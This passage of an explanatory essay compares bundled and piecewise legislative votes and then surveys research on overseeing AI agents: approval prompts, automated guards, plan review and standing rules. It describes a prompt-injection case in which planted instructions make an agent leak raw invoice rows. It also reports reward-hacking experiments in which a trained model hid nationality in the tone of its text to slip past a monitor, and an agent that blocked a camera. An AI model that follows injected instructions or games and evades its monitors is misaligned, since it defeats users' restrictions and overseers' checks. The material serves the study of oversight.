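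Cases like these show that splitting happens and that courts consider it a problem, but not how often it succeeds, because a project that escapes notice rarely ends up in court.

### When the package passes and the parts would not

The US Congress tried both methods on the same problem in 1850. Senator Henry Clay proposed a single bill to settle several disputes over slavery and territory. It would have admitted California as a free state, organized governments for New Mexico and Utah, and fixed the boundary of Texas. Clay hoped that members would accept the parts they disliked to get the parts they wanted. Instead, opponents of different parts combined against the bill, and on 31 July the Senate stripped out everything except Utah. Senator Stephen Douglas then promoted the measures as separate bills, and all of them became law by late September, with different majorities voting for them.

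This is about as close as history comes to a test of splitting, but splitting was not the only change. The new president, Millard Fillmore, put pressure on Congress in August, and the terms offered to Texas were different. The House also recombined the Texas and New Mexico measures to pass them.

More often, bundling helps proposals pass. In *logrolling*, members combine proposals that each have only minority support. Suppose five members vote on three local roads. Each road is worth 3 to a different one of the first three members and leaves each of the other four members worse off by 1. If the members vote on the roads separately, each road loses four to one. If they vote on all three as a package, each of the first three members gains 1 and each of the other two loses 3, so the package passes three to two, even though the five members together are worse off by 3.

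If each road were worth 5 to its supporter instead, the votes would be the same, but the package would leave the group better off by 3. Logrolling can therefore pass a worthwhile plan that would fail in pieces, but it can also pass a wasteful one, and no one can tell which it is from the vote count.

*Riding* means attaching an unpopular provision to a bill that would pass anyway. It works only if members cannot easily remove the provision, so it depends on who controls the final package. An *omnibus bill*, which covers many subjects, allows both practices.

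In 1981, House Republicans and conservative Democrats passed President Reagan's budget recommendations in full, over the objections of the committees responsible for the individual programmes. They used reconciliation, the procedure that Ferejohn and Krehbiel studied. Reconciliation lets Congress set an overall target first, but it also combines many changes in a single bill, so either the order of decisions or the bundling could cause a difference in the resulting budget.

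In 98 BC, Rome banned bills that combined unrelated measures. Today more than forty US state constitutions have a *single-subject rule*, which limits each bill to one subject, though the federal Constitution has none. These rules make it harder to pass an unpopular provision by attaching it to a popular bill, because members can vote on the provision by itself. They also block some useful compromises. Members can still trade votes across separate bills, but those whose projects pass first must then be trusted to vote for the others.

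It is hard to define what counts as one subject. "Transport" would cover all three roads in the example, and "public welfare" would cover almost anything. A court that reads the rule loosely lets most packages through, but one that reads it strictly may break up a plan whose parts depend on each other, such as a tax rise and the spending it pays for.

### Principle, clauses, then the whole bill

Many parliaments review a bill both as a whole and in parts. The British House of Commons first votes on the bill's principle at second reading. A committee then goes through the bill clause by clause and may amend it. The full House may amend it further before voting on the resulting bill at third reading.

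The final vote lets members reject a combination that nobody wants, such as the roommates' three purchases, but it cannot improve the package.

The order of the clauses can still matter, because under Commons procedure an amendment is out of order if it contradicts what the committee has already agreed. This is a version of the priority-to-the-past rule. At third reading, members can reject the resulting bill but have little chance to reopen an early decision that shaped it.

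France's National Assembly normally votes on each article of a bill and then on the whole text. Under Article 44 of the constitution, however, the government can demand a single vote on all or part of a bill, with only the amendments it has proposed or accepted. This *blocked vote* can keep legislators from undoing a compromise one article at a time, but it also lets the government pass provisions that would lose on their own.

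A final vote also lets members who want to defeat a bill support an amendment that makes it unacceptable to some of its backers, and then vote against the whole. The standard example is a 1956 US bill to help pay for school buildings. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed to deny the money to segregated schools, and the House accepted the amendment by 225 votes to 192. It then rejected the amended bill by 224 votes to 194, as southern Democrats who might have supported school aid voted against it. Many Republicans voted for the amendment and then against the bill. It is uncertain whether they changed the outcome, because the House narrowly rejected a similar bill the following year that did not include Powell's amendment.

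## Does approving an AI agent's actions one at a time let forbidden workflows through?

Approving actions one at a time can let forbidden workflows through, because a request that looks harmless by itself may complete something the user has ruled out. A reviewer who sees only that request cannot notice this. People also approve plainly dangerous requests after clicking through many prompts, because they stop paying attention to what is on the screen. The order of decisions itself matters when an early approval carries over to later actions, but there is much less evidence about how often that happens.

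### What an approval prompt shows

An agent acts by calling tools, for example to run a command, edit a file or send an email. Before a call that could do damage, the software that runs the agent pauses and asks the user for approval. The user can usually allow the call once, allow all calls of that kind from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent normally looks for another way to finish the task, so refusing a step does not reject the plan it belongs to.

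Companies present these prompts as the user's main protection. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it promised that ChatGPT "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". Passi and Singh quote this promise in *The Oversight Fallacy* and object that a chance to intervene helps little if the user cannot tell what the agent has done so far.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four asked users to approve actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by its permission settings and offered no way to approve in advance. Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex also appeared to send some requests to an automated reviewer, which spared users the prompts but gave them little insight into its decisions. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review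 the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on several paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), so the reviewer approving each action is now often a program.

A typical approval prompt shows the command or a short description of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A better description of the step would fix that, but it would not help where the description is already accurate and the trouble lies in earlier steps.

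### Summary totals only

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions and follows them, copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has authorised both the tool and the recipient, the file name is unremarkable, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains rows the user wanted to withhold from the auditor.

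They call a violation *local* if a reviewer can recognise it from the proposed action and its details, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, and *cumulative* if the reviewer must also relate the action to earlier ones.

The invoice case has the same logical form as the contract case. Its minimal inconsistent set has three propositions: only totals may leave, the file holds raw rows, and the file may go to the auditor. A reviewer who has the first two on record and follows the priority-to-the-past rule must refuse the third. The person at the prompt sees only the third, and is in the same position as the government that approved the defence increase after losing its minutes.

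Approving actions one at a time can let a forbidden workflow through even when no one is attacking the system. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90, each of which passes its check, but the day's total is $270, which exceeds the daily limit. In another example, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of past losses. The check runs when the file shows $210,000 and lets the account through. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check.

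Kurady and colleagues constructed these cases and ran no experiment, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. The purchasing agent needs a running total, which nobody was keeping, while the insurer already has the right rule but has to apply it again before issuing a quote.

### The same requests behind four prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, with a different interface for each group. After two practice rounds, every participant decided on 12 requests from an agent, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

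The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second interface added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction, showed the pending transfer beside the file's history, and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. It did not call this a violation, so participants still had to judge whether it was one.

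| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct decisions | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 33.2 seconds |

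Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the full log, almost three quarters of the whole improvement. About half of that drop came from showing the exact details alone. The remaining 10.8 points could come from either the history or the user's instructions, because the full log added both at once. People who had written the instructions themselves might have done better with the simpler prompts than these volunteers did.

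The last comparison is cleaner because both groups had the same facts. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence view. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Rearranging the facts probably helped, but the study is too small to rule out no effect. Participants also decided about five seconds faster with the consequence view and answered more questions about the situation correctly (81.7% against 76.7%), though the difference in correct answers is also uncertain. They found the work about as demanding as with the log, and much more demanding than with the conventional prompt.

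The gain did not appear for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey a consequence that passes through several files. They may be right, but an improvement of the average size would have meant only two or three fewer approvals out of 30, and chance could easily hide it.

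Better prompts also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 110 of 120 with the conventional prompt to 103 with the consequence view, while unsafe approvals fell from 66 to 29. That is an excellent trade when half of all requests are unsafe. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe, the same rates would mean about 31 fewer unsafe approvals per 10,000 requests and about 580 more refusals of legitimate requests, or roughly 19 for each unsafe approval prevented. This could still be worthwhile if a refusal wastes a minute and a leak is permanent. But the rates would probably change too, since people who almost never see a violation are likely to look less hard for one.

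The study has other limitations. The volunteers reviewed a fixed set of invented scenarios, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. The consequence statements were always correct, but in practice an automated monitor would write them and sometimes miss things. Most importantly for comparing step-by-step with whole-plan review, the study tested only different ways to review a step, and no group saw a complete plan before the agent started.

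### Dangerous requests in plain view

Participants in that study made errors even when they had the full log. They approved 10 of 40 local violations, which were visible in the request itself, and 29 of 80 cumulative violations, although every fact they needed was on the screen.

In everyday use, people see many permission prompts, and nearly all are harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave an approval rate of 93% and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because an attentive reviewer would also approve almost every routine command.

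In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The danger was visible in the prompt itself, so a log of earlier actions would not have helped testers recognize it.

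Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they worked in a test environment where mistakes could not harm their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual. The decline over a session may also be partly because people who click quickly see more prompts and so account for more of the later decisions. Even so, the 13.6% catch rate could rise considerably after correcting for these factors and still be low. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, even though it did not show many of the violations. They knew that reviewing was their whole task, and they saw 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

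Practitioners describe themselves as more attentive than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

These figures are self-reported, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care about the topic more than most. Salerno and colleagues think the last figure is probably too low. One interviewee said the agent kept asking for similar permissions, "so after that, I stopped caring".

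The survey also shows which cues people use when they do read. Three quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly two thirds at requests they did not expect. About two thirds are less likely to grant a request that does not fit the task. These habits are sensible for catching local violations, but they would not help with report.csv, because the user expects the agent to send a file to the auditor at that point.

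Some users give up on prompts altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had switched to a mode that approves everything. Passi and Singh argue that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because users who rarely see a failure grow complacent. Asking again is not much of a remedy either. When participants in an experiment set standing rules in advance, most of the out-of-scope actions that went through (133 of 148) did so because a person approved them when prompted, as Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

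### Automated guards on the same task

Automated guards don't get tired, so comparing them rules out fatigue as a factor. The usual label "step-level" is misleading, however, because it can mean a guard that receives only the current action or one that also reads what came before when deciding on each action. A "trajectory-level" guard judges the agent's whole run, often after it has finished. A guard's ability to catch a cumulative violation depends on how much it can read, and a guard that stops the agent before each step can read everything up to that point.

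*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports 60 runs of the same agent under each of three conditions. The agent had to share calendar information within a limit on total disclosure.

| Guard | Runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the purpose of the task | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps a total of what the agent has disclosed | 0 of 60 |

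The guard that kept a total also let all 120 harmless runs through. Its perfect score is unsurprising because it enforces the same limit that defines a failure here, and Pandey and colleagues do not present it as a separate discovery. The middle row is more informative. Judging each action against the purpose of the task made no measurable difference, because every disclosure served that purpose. The size of the problem also depends on the agent, since a second model never broke the limit, even without a guard.

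A model checking an agent's actions does not always do better with more history. *StepShield* (2026) gave the same model different amounts of an agent's history and scored how well it detected misbehaviour in time. The score was 0.52 with only the current step, 0.56 with three earlier steps and 0.59 with five, but it fell back to 0.55 with the entire history. The differences are modest, but they suggest that irrelevant early steps can distract a model, much as a long log can burden a person.

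A model reviewer doesn't tire, but it can also have the evidence of a violation and fail to connect it. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a model that judged agents from full transcripts, including every tool call, missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a combination of fixed rules and model judgment had found. When the model was also given the system's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The fixed rules found those 12 by matching the details of tool calls directly.

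Published scores for guards that review single steps and guards that review whole runs usually come from different cases, which makes them hard to compare. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same guards on both kinds of benchmark in *StepGuard*. GPT-5.4 averaged 83.0% accuracy on whole runs and 81.3% on single steps, while TS-Guard, a model built to judge proposed actions, averaged 71.5% on whole runs and 84.0% on single steps. These scores don't establish that either level of review is easier or safer, because the runs and the steps came from separate collections.

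### Where the order itself matters

None of these failures inherently depends on the order of decisions. If each check covers only one of the purchasing agent's purchases, all three pass in any order. A guard that keeps a running total would block whichever purchase came third, so order would matter, as it does with a running limit on risk.

Standing permissions make the result depend more strongly on order. Suppose a user would allow a harmless Python script but refuse one that wipes a database. If the harmless script comes first and the user clicks "don't ask again" for Python, the destructive script later runs without a prompt. If the destructive script comes first, the user refuses it. The user's view of each script is the same in both cases, but the outcome differs because, under the priority-to-the-past rule, the first approval implies the second. The user's dispositions also conflict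 in the way List's theorem requires, since someone willing to let every Python script run cannot consistently refuse this one.

The conditions for this are common. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and notes that a rule allowing any Python script is practically the same as allowing any command. Claude Code's automated mode ignores such broad rules. The 62% figure doesn't measure how often these rules let through something the user would have refused. A direct test would require presenting the same actions to reviewers in different orders, which neither Anthropic nor Hossain and colleagues did.

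An earlier approval can also influence an automated reviewer that doesn't have to follow it. Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the data that the tools return. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Such a reviewer could reach a different decision on the same action if the earlier request had come later.

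The order of actions can change what they do. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a database query and an update to an outside project-management service. Each is acceptable alone, but the policy forbids the query followed by the update, because records could flow from the database to the outside service. If the update goes out first, it cannot contain those records. A reviewer who allows one sequence and forbids the other is consistent, because the two plans have different consequences.

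The order of steps can also change which one gets blamed without changing the result. In an example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurance file has four irregularities, and any file with three or more must go to a senior reviewer. Two automated steps each remove one irregularity for a defensible reason. The file still qualifies for senior review after the first step but not after the second. This happens in either order, so an investigator looking for the single step that broke the policy will identify whichever ran last.

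## Does reviewing an AI agent's whole plan work better?

There is little evidence so far that reviewing an AI agent's whole plan works better. In the largest experiment, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. A smaller study found fewer problematic actions under plan-based oversight, but people's ability to stop such an action once it appeared did not improve as much. No published study appears to have put the same plans through both whole-plan and step-by-step review and compared which ones people accept.

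Whole-plan review of an agent can mean several things. A user may approve the agent's plan before it starts, which *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls *plan preview* and distinguishes from confirming individual steps. A user may also write standing rules in advance for any plan the agent makes. Or the user may let the agent finish and then check the full record, which can reveal mistakes, though some, such as a sent email, can't be undone by then. Many people already work this way. Only 30.8% of the software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey review an agent's changes step by step.

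Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This gap doesn't show that people examine plans more closely, because a plan contains many steps. If users objected to each step 3% of the time, independently, and rejected a plan whenever they objected to any step, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. Users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

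### Convincing plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest to a direct comparison. In the study, 248 participants each supervised a GPT-3.5 agent on six simulated everyday errands, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

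Three of the agent's plans were sound and three contained mistakes. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Of these participants, 127 could not edit the plans, so they all judged the same ones. On average, 87% of them trusted the sound plans and 87% trusted the flawed ones.

Some of that trust was reasonable, because a flawed plan can still work. The credit card plan contained a mistake, yet the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help. But the currency exchange plan failed every time unless someone changed it, and about 84% of the same people trusted it.

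The table shows how often the agent completed the errands correctly.

| What people could review | All six errands | Currency exchange | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 6% |
| Each action | 53% | 0% | 23% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 22% |

The last two columns show why neither kind of review can replace the other. The currency errand required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent missed one because it took only one action per step. People reviewing the plan could split the step, but people reviewing actions could not add one. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and only people reviewing its actions could correct that. In both cases, most people missed the problem even when they could have fixed it.

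Editing could also make a good plan worse. The agent set an alarm correctly 95% of the time when left alone, but only 75% of the time when people reviewed just the plan. Across all six errands, neither kind of review reliably changed accuracy.

Participants could edit a plan or leave it alone but could not reject it, so the experiment doesn't show which plans they would have approved. It also tested whether the agent did the job correctly, not whether it did something the user had forbidden. Today's agents would make far fewer mistakes on these errands than GPT-3.5 did, though their remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

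Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, looked more directly at unwanted actions by comparing four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people did not get better to the same degree at intervening once such an action became visible. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. Interviews and comments suggested that, to step in, people needed to recognise that a risky moment called for their judgment, as well as have the controls.

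This is the best evidence in favour of plans, and it suggests that their benefit comes mainly from what the agent goes on to do. But the study was small and found only an association. It also measured how often problems arose, so it doesn't show whether people can recognise a bad plan.

### Why an approved plan can still go wrong

Some important decisions only come up while an agent is carrying out its plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Any sensible plan would be to look up the prices, multiply and subtract. But ticket prices varied by day, Washington State residents paid a different rate, and the agent often could not find the price for a child and estimated it. None of these problems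 was visible in the plan. Users also changed their goals as results came in, for example by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu.

The agent may also depart from the plan, or follow it badly. In the errands experiment, 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan still ended with the wrong result. Only 2.6% of these failures involved choosing the wrong action. In almost half, the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, and in most of the rest it failed to produce a valid action. Approving the list of actions in advance would not have prevented either kind of failure.

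It can even be hard to tell whether an agent kept to its plan. For *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), two people independently read 100 runs in which an agent declared a plan and then carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. They agreed in only 71 runs on whether the agent had preserved the plan's structure. Their kappa score was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic checker agreed with each of them about as weakly. A rule that the agent must follow the approved plan is therefore hard to enforce unless the plan is very precise.

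But precise plans are long, and people tire of reading them. One participant in the errands experiment found the plans far too detailed. Another admitted, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." A shorter plan is easier to read but leaves out details where many mistakes occur.

Fixing a plan in advance has one clear security advantage. If the software had held the invoice agent to a plan it wrote before opening any supplier's documents, the instructions hidden in the supplier's note could not have added a step that copied raw invoice rows into the auditor's file. But the same restriction would keep the agent from responding to a surprise that was not an attack. A plan can include branches, such as "if the totals do not match, stop and ask", but only for situations that someone has foreseen.

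### When it pays to stop after the first step

Suppose an agent proposes to move a shop's customer records to a new system in two steps. Step one copies a small sample, which reveals whether the old records fit the new format and has a payoff of −1. Step two moves all the records. There is a 70% chance that the records fit, in which case step two has a payoff of 10. If they don't fit, step two damages them and has a payoff of −10.

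| Decision | Records fit (70%) | Records don't fit (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commit to both steps | 9 | −11 | 3 |
| Approve step one, then decide | 9 | −1 | 6 |

The plan is worth approving as a whole, but keeping the right to stop doubles its value. If the sample shows that the records don't fit, stopping after step one limits the loss to 1, compared with 11 for carrying on.

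The same reasoning applies more generally. Write v for the value of the remaining steps, given what the first step reveals, and E for the average over everything it might reveal. Then

E[max(v, 0)] ≥ max(E[v], 0).

The left side is the value of deciding after the information arrives, which is 7 in the example, and the right side is the value of deciding before it arrives, which is 4. The two sides are equal when nothing the first step could reveal would change the decision, so a checkpoint is useful only where the reviewer might stop the agent.

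The inequality assumes that the reviewer reads the result correctly. If the reviewer misses a share m of the bad samples, the expected value falls from 6 to 6 − 3m. Testers in Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who caught bad samples at that rate would raise the plan's value from 3 to about 3.4. Mistaken refusals lower the expected value even more here, because good samples are more common than bad ones. A reviewer who caught every bad sample but also stopped 43% of the good ones would do no better than someone who committed to both steps at the start.

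Stopping must also be cheap. It is cheap after copying a sample, but less so after digging the foundations of a house.

Like those foundations, step one loses 1 if step two doesn't follow. The reviewer needs to see the whole plan to know why step one is worthwhile, but does not need to approve step two yet.

### Where to put the checks

Checking after every step takes time, but finding an early mistake only at the end means redoing more work. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in a 30-step task, equally likely at any step, and must redo everything from that point. With a single check at the end, it redoes 15.5 steps on average. With a check after every ten steps, it redoes 5.5, so two extra checks save ten steps of work. Checking every step reduces the repeated work to one step but requires 30 checks instead of one.

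Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model of this trade-off. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly checked the result, read through the history to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work that followed. The model uses the expected time for each activity to place checks at regular intervals that minimize the total time.

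They then tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised agents and fixed the agents' mistakes both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the time per task by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The experiment did not compare the schedule with approval of every action.

This evidence concerns time and repair, not safety. The model measures a mistake by the minutes lost, which makes sense for a spreadsheet that the agent can redo. But if the agent sends confidential records to the wrong person at step three, a check at step ten is too late. A schedule designed for safety would put a check before each irreversible action.

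### Rules written in advance

Standing rules cover kinds of action rather than particular steps, so they don't require predicting the agent's plan. Yan tested them with 113 people who did not work in software. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond the tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

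One group approved or denied each action. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and asked about the other ten, which included every action that overreached. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Wrote rules |
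|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The 14.5-point gap between the rule writers and the automated reviewer was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

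Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules just sent the decision back to a prompt. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without further effort from participants, and the ten "allow" rules let 15 others through. If the participants who wrote rules had approved the remaining actions at the same rate as the group that saw every prompt, they would have blocked about 61% of overreaching actions, slightly more than that group did.

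It is unclear why the rule-writing group approved so much more. Part of the reason may be that the strictest people chose "never" for some actions, so the people prompted about those actions were more lenient. But this cannot explain why the group as a whole blocked less. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned people at random only at first and later recruited extra participants just for the rule-writing group.

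Approving overreach was not necessarily a mistake either. Yan defined overreach by the assigned tasks, and someone who accepted an unrequested offer of $12 travel insurance may have wanted it. The results show more clearly that most people postpone a decision when such rules let them.

### Reading the record afterwards

A reviewer who waits until the end has all the information but still has to find the part that matters. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and keeps a record of its steps. Users can edit its plan, approve consequential actions and take over the browser.

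Those controls did not prevent errors in the first study. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended in a wrong answer. The most common cause was the estimated child's price, which affected six attempts. Three of the six people noticed it, and none of them got the right answer.

In the second study, people judged finished work with the help of different summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Many who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable, much as people in the errands experiment trusted plans that looked sensible.

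The third study added requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence to the ordinary record, and gave each person four questions with each version. People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary record and 37 of 48 with the new one, a difference far too small to show that the additions helped. When people spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new record, down from 271. When they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this, since the ticks repeated what the agent had reported, even when the report was wrong.

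Programmers run into a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, and believed they had checked enough, but never generated the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Smaller tasks help. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small jobs, which made the work easier to review afterwards and reduced the need to watch it live.

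### Approving steps in training

The strongest argument for step-by-step approval comes from how developers train agents. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and learns to act in ways that earn more reward. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A *multi-step* hack combines two or more actions that achieve nothing by themselves, so a reviewer may see nothing wrong with any one of them.

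Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive for such combinations instead of trying to detect them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards.

It can therefore profit from an action now that sets up a hack later. An agent trained with MONA learns to maximise

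reward now + the overseer's approval now.

The overseer's approval is a score for how much an action seems likely to help with the rest of the task. Because the overseer looks ahead, the agent can still learn to take preparatory steps, such as digging foundations for a house. But the agent gains nothing from such a step unless the overseer also thinks it is a good idea. The overseer may consider the results of earlier actions, but the score must not depend on how the action under review turns out.

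In one experiment, a language model handled invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time, so the model could get more decisions right if it cheated by hinting at nationality in the rewritten text.

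The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and the monitor caught almost nothing. The model had learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher asking for $5,000 favourably, but for an English applicant with identical finances it stressed how little income was left over. The second step then used these hints. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as high as possible without knowing the nationality. Both models received the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from whether training credited the first step with the second step's reward.

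The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary model still left it out. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step by having a fixed copy of a model make the loan decision, then checking the result. The agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to that model through the tone of its summary.

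MONA lowers performance because the agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move experts first took for a blunder, which an overseer would probably not have approved. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring first and considered MONA probably unnecessary.

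A later paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), examines what happens when the overseer is imperfect. It uses another of the original experiments, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the data released with the original paper, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

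Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version of the agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that rarely finishes a task has few chances to cheat at it. These were small pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. They don't show whether an agent with a realistic overseer can become good at its task without learning to cheat.

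## How much does it help if the reviewer remembers earlier steps?

Memory lets a reviewer block forbidden combinations that build up over several steps. In one test, a monitor caught 86% of such violations with its record of earlier steps and 20% without it. But memory also makes the result depend on the order of the steps, and it doesn't help when nobody proposes a necessary step.

### Checking each step against everything accepted so far

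Suppose a rulebook classifies every possible set of steps as permitted or forbidden, and permits doing nothing. The reviewer keeps a list of accepted steps and accepts a new step only if the list with that step added is also a permitted set.

Suppose the reviewer remembers the steps already approved and approves a new one only if the whole list would still be permitted. This is the priority-to-the-past rule, with permission in place of logical consistency. The reviewer never ends up with a forbidden combination, whatever the order of the steps, because the list starts out permitted and every addition keeps it permitted.

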